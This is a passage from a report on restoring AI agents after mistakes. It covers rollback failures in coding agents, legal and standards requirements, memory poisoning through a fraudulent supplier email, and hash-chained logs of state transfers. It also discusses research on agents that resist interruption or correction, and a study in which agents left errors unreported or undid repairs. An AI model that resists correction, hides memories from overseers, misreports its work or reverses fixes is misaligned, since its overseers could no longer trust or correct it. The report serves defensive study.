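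According to the documentation for Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, returning to a checkpoint discards any edits the user has made by hand since then. Kiro also doesn't track changes that the agent makes through shell commands, so a rollback can delete the user's work while leaving some of the agent's unwanted changes in place.

In Hapuarachchi's Kilo Code case, the revert function undid the main agent's edits but not those of its subagents. Cursor has had the same problem. In the forum thread *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents*, Cursor support calls it a known issue and recommends using Git to undo the remaining changes. Users who don't know about the problem could easily believe they have returned to the checkpoint, especially if the subagents changed files that the users rarely open.

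Those functions had limits that their users didn't expect, but others malfunctioned. A Cursor user reported in *Critical Data Loss Bug* that undo had deleted files instead of reverting the changes in them, and support staff replied that several users had encountered similar behaviour. Users of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, described the same fault in *Bug Report*. One had lost files this way twice in a day but still had everything in Git.

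### What the successful recoveries had in common

In Lemkin's case, the product's own rollback function clearly worked. In most of the other recoveries, the data came from a copy that the agent's undo function did not control, such as Railway's backups or, for several coders, Git. In *Undo changes deleted entire repo*, a Cursor user whose project folder had disappeared copied the files to a new folder through a terminal, then retrieved the latest changes from the editor's local history. This took a couple of hours.

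Such copies can restore only the work saved in their last update. In *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, a command from the agent emptied about 54 files, and the undo button had no visible effect. The user restored the project from Git but lost everything added since the last saved version. Saving a version before every agent session would limit this kind of loss and take almost no effort.

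The same report shows why it is useful to record the order of events. The agent had reported that the program built successfully, but the build took place before the command that emptied the files. Only someone who knew this order could tell that the successful build did not show the code was still intact.

Hapuarachchi gives a similar explanation for the seven full recoveries with trace logs. A saved transcript or event log let the operator find and repair what had gone wrong. The log did not restore anything itself, so these recoveries also depended on a person with the time and skill to use it. But a log can help with any kind of damage, even damage no checkpoint covers, and reading it risks no further losses.

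A log is useful only if it survives the accident. If an agent keeps its transcript in the user's home directory, a command that deletes the directory also deletes the transcript. PocketOS could rebuild many bookings because other companies held payment records and emails that its agent had not touched. But outside records may not explain why an agent acted. The invoice agent's company could see from its bank statement that money went to the new account, but it would still need the agent's log to trace the payment back to the fraudster's email.

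## What do laws and standards ask for, and how can recovery be tested?

Lemkin, Crane and Guillemot depended on whatever they or their suppliers had set up before the accident. Laws and standards can require some of these arrangements. Most current ones deal with stopping an agent, reversing what it did or erasing personal data, and few mention repairing what an agent has stored.

### Stopping and overriding under the EU AI Act

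The EU's AI Act places its main duties on *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires that people can oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. Under the wording as of July 2026, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to detect and address anomalies, and to "disregard, override or reverse the output". They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

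These powers cover a system's output and operation, but the article doesn't mention memory or context. Suppose a recruitment agent has stored a false note that a university lost its accreditation. A recruiter can overrule each resulting rejection and stop the agent. Both powers work as the article requires, but after a restart the agent will reject the university's next graduate. A regulator could argue that an agent with a false note isn't in a safe state, or that deleting the note is part of addressing an anomaly, but the wording leaves this open.

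Article 15 comes closer, because it requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to limit feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. An agent that rereads its own notes has such a loop, but if its weights never change, it is unclear whether it counts as a system that keeps learning.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, they probably won't cover the invoice agent, because the Act doesn't list paying suppliers as a high-risk use.

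### Erasing personal data, and keeping it as evidence

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data in certain cases, for example when it no longer needs the data. The right applies wherever the data are stored, so it covers personal data in an agent's summaries and stored memories as well as in the original messages. If the organisation has passed the data on, it must also tell the recipients about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

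The regulation is of limited use to an overseer who wants to repair an agent. It protects only data about individuals, so it usually doesn't cover Brandt's account number, because Brandt is a company. It also requires a guarantee only about the agent's state, not about its behaviour.

Article 17 has exceptions, including one for data that an organisation needs for legal claims. The need to keep evidence can conflict with erasure, as it did in a lawsuit in the United States. The New York Times and other publishers had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence. In May 2025 the magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve the output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Until then, OpenAI had normally erased a chat within 30 days after a user deleted it.

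The order covered most consumer accounts, but not business customers on the Enterprise plan or operators with a zero-retention agreement. It applied until 26 September 2025, and OpenAI kept the data it had already saved under the order. During those months, when a user deleted a chat, it disappeared from their view but OpenAI kept a copy. OpenAI said it stored these copies separately and that only a small legal and security team could access them.

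The deletion still had some effect, because a chat in a sealed archive can't enter a later context. That may be enough for an overseer concerned with what the agent does next, but not for someone who deleted a medical question so that nobody could ever read it. A company that archives the evidence of a fraud should therefore restrict who may open it and set a date for destroying it.

### Guidance written for agents

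The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists memory among the core components of an agent. It treats persistent memory as an added risk when an agent handles sensitive data, names memory poisoning as a common threat, and advises companies to limit the memory that agents share. For recovery, it advises them to consider how easily each action can be reversed, require approval for irreversible ones, and prepare ways to take a faulty agent offline, but it has no procedure for restoring a poisoned memory. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

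In one of IMDA's case studies, the software company Dayos uses reversibility to decide which internal IT requests its agent may handle alone. The agent completes about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer because staff can reverse these actions. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't act on the remaining 10%, such as security changes. A reviewer checks a sample of the automatic cases every two weeks.

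This works less well when a reversible action leads to an irreversible one. Dayos's criteria might rate changing a supplier's account number in a spreadsheet as harmless, since anyone can change it back. But the next payment relies on that number, and two weeks is long enough for a fraudster to empty an account. The company should rate an edit by the worst action that depends on it.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of security risks, addresses stored state most directly. Its February 2025 guide to threats against agents recommends taking snapshots of memory to investigate an attack and to roll memory back afterwards. OWASP later gave memory and context poisoning its own category in the top ten risks for agentic applications.

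In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still preparing its guidance. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) asked to what extent companies already use "undoes, rollbacks, or negations for unwanted actions". The request covered only agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists monitoring with rollback among the most common requests in the replies. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents widely agreed that existing security practices need adapting for agents and wanted government help applying them.

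NIST plans to provide some of this help through *overlays*, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, last updated in October 2026, lists overlays for single agents and for groups of agents as proposals, and offers a draft outline only for predictive AI. (US agencies now have to use the term "super intelligence" for AI.) The general catalogue already includes a control for returning a system to a known state after a failure or an attack. An overlay would need to define that state for an agent with months of memories.

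| Text | What it mainly covers | What it covers of accumulated state | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Stopping a system; overriding or reversing its output | Nothing explicit | Yes, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 17 | Erasing personal data | Personal data in any store | Yes |
| Singapore's framework | Approval, reversibility of actions, shutdown | Memory as a source of risk | No |
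| OWASP's guide | Threats to agents and defences | Snapshots and rollback of memory | No |
| NIST's request | Security of agents that act on outside systems | Undoing actions, but not memory as such | No; guidance in preparation |

### Would an agent accept being stopped?

Most of these texts assume that an agent stops when someone tells it to. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this assumption for agents that learn from rewards. If people often interrupt such an agent before it collects a reward, it may learn to avoid the interruptions. They call an agent *safely interruptible* if it eventually learns the behaviour it would have learned without interruptions. Q-learning, a standard method that values each action by the best that could follow it, has this property as long as the agent keeps exploring enough. Sarsa, a related method, values actions by what the agent does next,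 including when people interrupt it, so it needs a small change to become safely interruptible. The result assumes that the agent's incentives come from this kind of learning. The invoice agent's weights don't change during use, so it can't learn to avoid interruptions in this way, but it could store a note that payments go through more smoothly when the clerk is at lunch.

Nate Soares and colleagues assumed a more capable agent in their 2015 paper on *corrigibility*, meaning an agent's willingness to let people correct it. An agent that plans ahead to achieve a fixed goal has a reason to resist correction, because it expects to achieve less of that goal if corrected. They tried adding a bonus for shutting down, so that the agent expected the same value whether or not someone pressed the stop button. This removed its reason to prevent the press, but gave it no reason to keep the button working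 or to build one into any new agents it created. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements. An agent with such incentives might hide a copy of a memory that its overseer wanted to delete. No such motive was involved in the reset and deletion failures described so far, where ordinary software restored the old content.

### Recording each transfer of state

To check whether a repair worked, an overseer needs to know where the false information went. Shah and Kathrotia divide the harness's work into eight kinds of *transfer*, each moving state from one place to another. The harness writes a record of every transfer, including the time, who acted, who approved it, and labels for how trustworthy and how confidential the material is. The record also includes a *hash* of the material, a short code that changes if the material changes. The table applies this to the Brandt fraud.

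| Transfer | What the record would show | Can a program check it without a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent read an email from an outside sender | Yes |
| Context assembly | The harness loaded the note on Brandt before a payment | Yes |
| Compaction | The summary kept the account number but dropped the clerk's warning | Numbers and names, yes; reworded instructions, no |
| Memory write | The note came from that email | Its source, yes; how much authority to give it, no |
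| Consolidation | The monthly supplier profile used that note | Its sources, yes; how much authority to give it, no |
| Action | The agent paid the new account under a certain approval, which it had used once | Yes |
| Rollback | The files went back to Monday, but the memory did not | Yes |
| Delegation | The forecasting agent received the new account number | Yes |

None of the checks in the table would show that the email was false. Shah and Kathrotia point out that coding agents can test what they store, but office work rarely has an automatic way to check whether something is true. The records would help the company most after Brandt's call, when it knows which email to trace.

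Checks that don't need a model are faster, and an attacker can't use persuasive text to change the result of comparing two numbers. Where a model is necessary, the paper's design limits what an attacker can influence. For instance, the harness can list the clerk's instructions before the agent reads any outside email. After compaction, a model judges whether the summary still contains each instruction, and a fixed rule blocks the summary if any are missing.

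The records form a chain. If $r_i$ is the content of record $i$, its hash $h_i$ also depends on the hash of the record before it:

$$h_i = \text{hash}(r_i, h_{i-1})$$

Changing an old record changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next record. This reveals tampering only if the tamperer can't also rewrite every later record, so the log has to be somewhere the agent can't reach. It also belongs there because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted, and because a rollback that removes part of the conversation shouldn't remove the record of a payment or of an approval that the agent has already used. The harness also has to write the source labels itself. In an experiment that Shah and Kathrotia cite, one planted line of text fooled a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged.

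They built a test version and ran it on 240 sequences of steps. Half were harmless, and the other half each contained one of six kinds of fault, such as a lost instruction, a reused approval or an incomplete rollback. They compared their records with two kinds of log that are more common.

| What the log contained | Faults detected (%) | Harmless runs wrongly flagged (%) | Faults traced to the right step (%) |
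|---|---|---|---|
| Standard traces of the agent's activity | 23.3 | 35.0 | 10.8 |
| Tool calls only | 16.7 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Transfer records, checked without a model | 91.7 | 0 | 91.7 |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3 | 0 | 98.3 |

Checks on the standard traces flagged many harmless runs because the traces didn't record approvals, so an authorised payment looked the same as an unauthorised one. When run without a model, the new checks missed only some instructions that a summary had lost through rewording. Without information about which item came from which, the share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%.

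The high scores partly result from the experiment's design. The researchers chose six kinds of fault that their records were meant to reveal, while the other logs lacked the necessary fields. They say their system still needs testing with live models in real operation. The experiment shows that these records contain enough information to find such faults, but not that a company would find 98% of its real ones. The records also can't cover actions that bypass the harness. Commercial providers hide their caches, so the harness can only log that the cache is hidden and resend the cleaned text after a rollback.

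Processing time and storage are unlikely to be the main obstacles. Most records took about 12 to 22 millionths of a second to write and check, excluding checks that need a model. A thousand records take up about half a megabyte. Agents that work from screenshots need far more space because the log has to keep the images.

Privacy is a harder problem, because tracing a memory back to its source requires the company to keep the original conversation for as long as the memory exists, which can conflict with a request for erasure. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing identifiers as hashes made with a secret key, and keeping full text in an encrypted or restricted store. IMDA advises companies to make sure that nobody can delete the records of an agent's failures, so a company that follows this advice still has to plan for any personal information in those records.

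### Can agents repair their own errors?

An overseer who traces an error could tell the agent to fix it. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested how well this works. They had ten open-weight models attempt customer service tasks, sequences of tool commands and errands in personal apps. From 4,568 attempts, they selected 129 errors that the models had made on their own, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line. In that case the tool reports success, so the agent gets no warning of its mistake.

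For each error, they saved the conversation and the state of the simulated systems just after the mistake. They then had 12 models continue from that point under four conditions: with no help, after being told that an earlier action was wrong, after being told which action was wrong, and with a repair plan. This produced 5,760 continuations.

For a *complete recovery*, the model had to correct the error, leave protected data intact and finish the task. In customer service tasks, it also had to tell the user about the error, follow the company's policies and make no false claims. The table gives percentages for some of the models. The two from OpenAI, GPT-6.1-sol and GPT-5.4-mini, did not attempt the errands in personal apps.

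| Model | Complete, no help | Complete, told of an error | Complete, told which action | Complete, with a plan | Error corrected, with a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 16 | 15 | 16 | 27 | 43 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 19 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 14 |
| All 12 models | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 11 |

These rates make the models look worse than they should, because some errors could not be fixed. The researchers fixed 57 of the 129 errors themselves, proved that 15 were impossible to fix, and could not determine whether the other 57 were fixable. On the fixable errors in customer service and tool commands, GPT-6.1-sol completed 54% of recoveries with a plan, while six of the 12 models completed fewer than 10%.

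Telling most models that an error existed, or even where it was, made almost no difference to how often they corrected it. GPT-6.1-sol did benefit in the customer service tasks, where it corrected 24% of errors without help, 29% when told of an error, 37% when told which action was wrong and 42% with a plan. The plan described what the wrong action had changed and, where the researchers had found one, a tested way to undo it. A clerk's instruction with similar detail, such as "Restore the old account number in the supplier list and in your note on Brandt, and cancel Friday's payment", is therefore more likely to work than "you got Brandt's account wrong".

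An agent can complete a task without correcting an error. In the personal apps, 40 of the 84 continuations that passed the original success test left the error in place, including cases with a duplicate payment. Llama-3.3-70B had the opposite problem in customer service. With a plan, it corrected ten errors but never achieved what the user wanted. Many models also didn't tell the user about the error. Without a plan, GPT-6.1-sol did so in 74% of its customer service runs, and no other model did so in more than 6%.

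Some agents later undid a successful repair. Agents with a plan did this in 13 of the 84 runs on tool commands in which the model had corrected the error. In a separate check, the researchers' software corrected the error before the agent continued, and the agent undid the correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs. An overseer who restores the supplier list by hand therefore can't assume it will stay correct, especially if the conversation still contains the reasons for the wrong entry.

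The study also examined when repair stops being possible. In 30 of the tool command attempts, the researchers checked each later state. For nine errors, they could identify the exact moment when repair became impossible, and it was always the wrong action itself, so only prevention would have helped. Another 14 errors were still fixable at the end, which left plenty of time for someone to notice them.

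All these errors came from open-weight models, and most continuations started from another model's mistake. Dokme and colleagues ran each combination only once in the main study. They included no commercial models from Anthropic or Google, so stronger systems may do better. They tested repairs by the agent, not resets or rollbacks by an overseer, but the method of restoring several agents to the same faulty state would work for those too.

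### A test plan for the invoice agent

The company can combine these methods to test its own agent before a real fraud occurs. The test requires a copy of the agent with a simulated mailbox and bank.

1. **Plant a marked item.** The company starts two copies of the agent from the same state. One receives an email in which "Brandt" announces an account number that occurs nowhere else and gives an invented reason, such as a merger with a bank that doesn't exist. The other receives an ordinary email from Brandt of similar length. The number makes exact copies easy to find, and the invented bank can reveal paraphrases that leave the number out.
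2. **Let it spread.** Both copies work through the same three simulated weeks. These include a compaction, a monthly supplier profile, a message to the forecasting agent and a payment. The company then saves the complete state of both, including the simulated mailbox and bank.
3. **Apply one operation at a time.** For each operation, the company starts again from the saved states and treats both copies in the same way. If only one copy received the clerk's warning, the company couldn't tell whether a difference came from the email or from the warning.
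4. **Leave one exposed copy unrepaired.** If this copy pays the right account anyway, the email had no effect on payments, and a good result after a repair proves nothing.

Saleh and colleagues used the same kind of pair to test whether deleted secrets survived. The company needs to ask more than their single question about a secret, because each operation can fail differently.

| Operation | What to check in the stored state | What to test in the agent's behaviour |
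|---|---|---|
| Correction | Did the agent update the note and the spreadsheet? | Does it pay the right account now, and again after the next compaction? |
| Override | Is the new rule still in the context after a compaction? | Does it also stop recommending the false account to the clerk? |
| Reset | Does its first request match a new agent's, apart from the date and task? | Which account does it use when Brandt's next invoice arrives? |
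| Rollback | Do the files, conversation and memory come from the same moment? | Does it repeat a payment or reuse an old approval? |
| Deletion | Does any store, log or backup still contain the number or the invented bank? | Does it use or reveal either one, and does it still know its other suppliers? |
| Compensation | Does the simulated bank show exactly one refund? | Does it record the refund correctly and pay Brandt only once? |

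If the company runs the model on its own server, it should also rerun the last step on the same input tokens, once with the old cache and once with a rebuilt one, as Zhang and Yang did. After each repair, the company should send both copies a second fraudulent email. It should leave the first email in the mailbox unless the repair includes removing it, because the agent could read it again in real use. The company should let the repaired copy work for a few more simulated days before the final check, since agents sometimes undo a correction.

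One trial of each kind is not enough, because the agent's answers vary. Let $p_r$ be the share of trials in which the repaired copy pays a wrong account, and $p_c$ the same share for the copy that never saw the first email. With $n$ independent trials of each, the difference and its approximate margin of error at 95% confidence are

$$\Delta = p_r - p_c, \qquad \text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_r(1-p_r) + p_c(1-p_c)}{n}}$$

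Suppose the repaired copy falls for the second email in 9% of trials and the other copy in 5%. With 100 trials each, the 4-point difference has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it could easily be chance. With 1,000 trials each, the margin is about 2 points, and the company can conclude that the repair was incomplete. If the repaired copy makes no mistake in 100 trials, its true error rate could still be about 3%.

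Trials that all start from the same saved state also show only how well the company can repair that one state. In another run, the agent might have put the false account into a different summary. The company should therefore repeat the first two steps several times, even if this leaves fewer trials for each saved state.

The company should report both results for every operation, because either can reveal a problem that the other misses. If the search finds nothing but the agent still prefers the false account more often than its paired copy does, the search left out a store. If the search finds the false account in an old summary but the two copies behave alike, the repair works only as long as the model ignores that summary.

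IMDA recommends a review when the model or its tools change, and the company could repeat the plan after the same changes. After a model update, it should at least repeat the tests of behaviour. If someone connects a new notes app or a second agent, the company has to add the new app's or agent's store to the search before repeating the plan.
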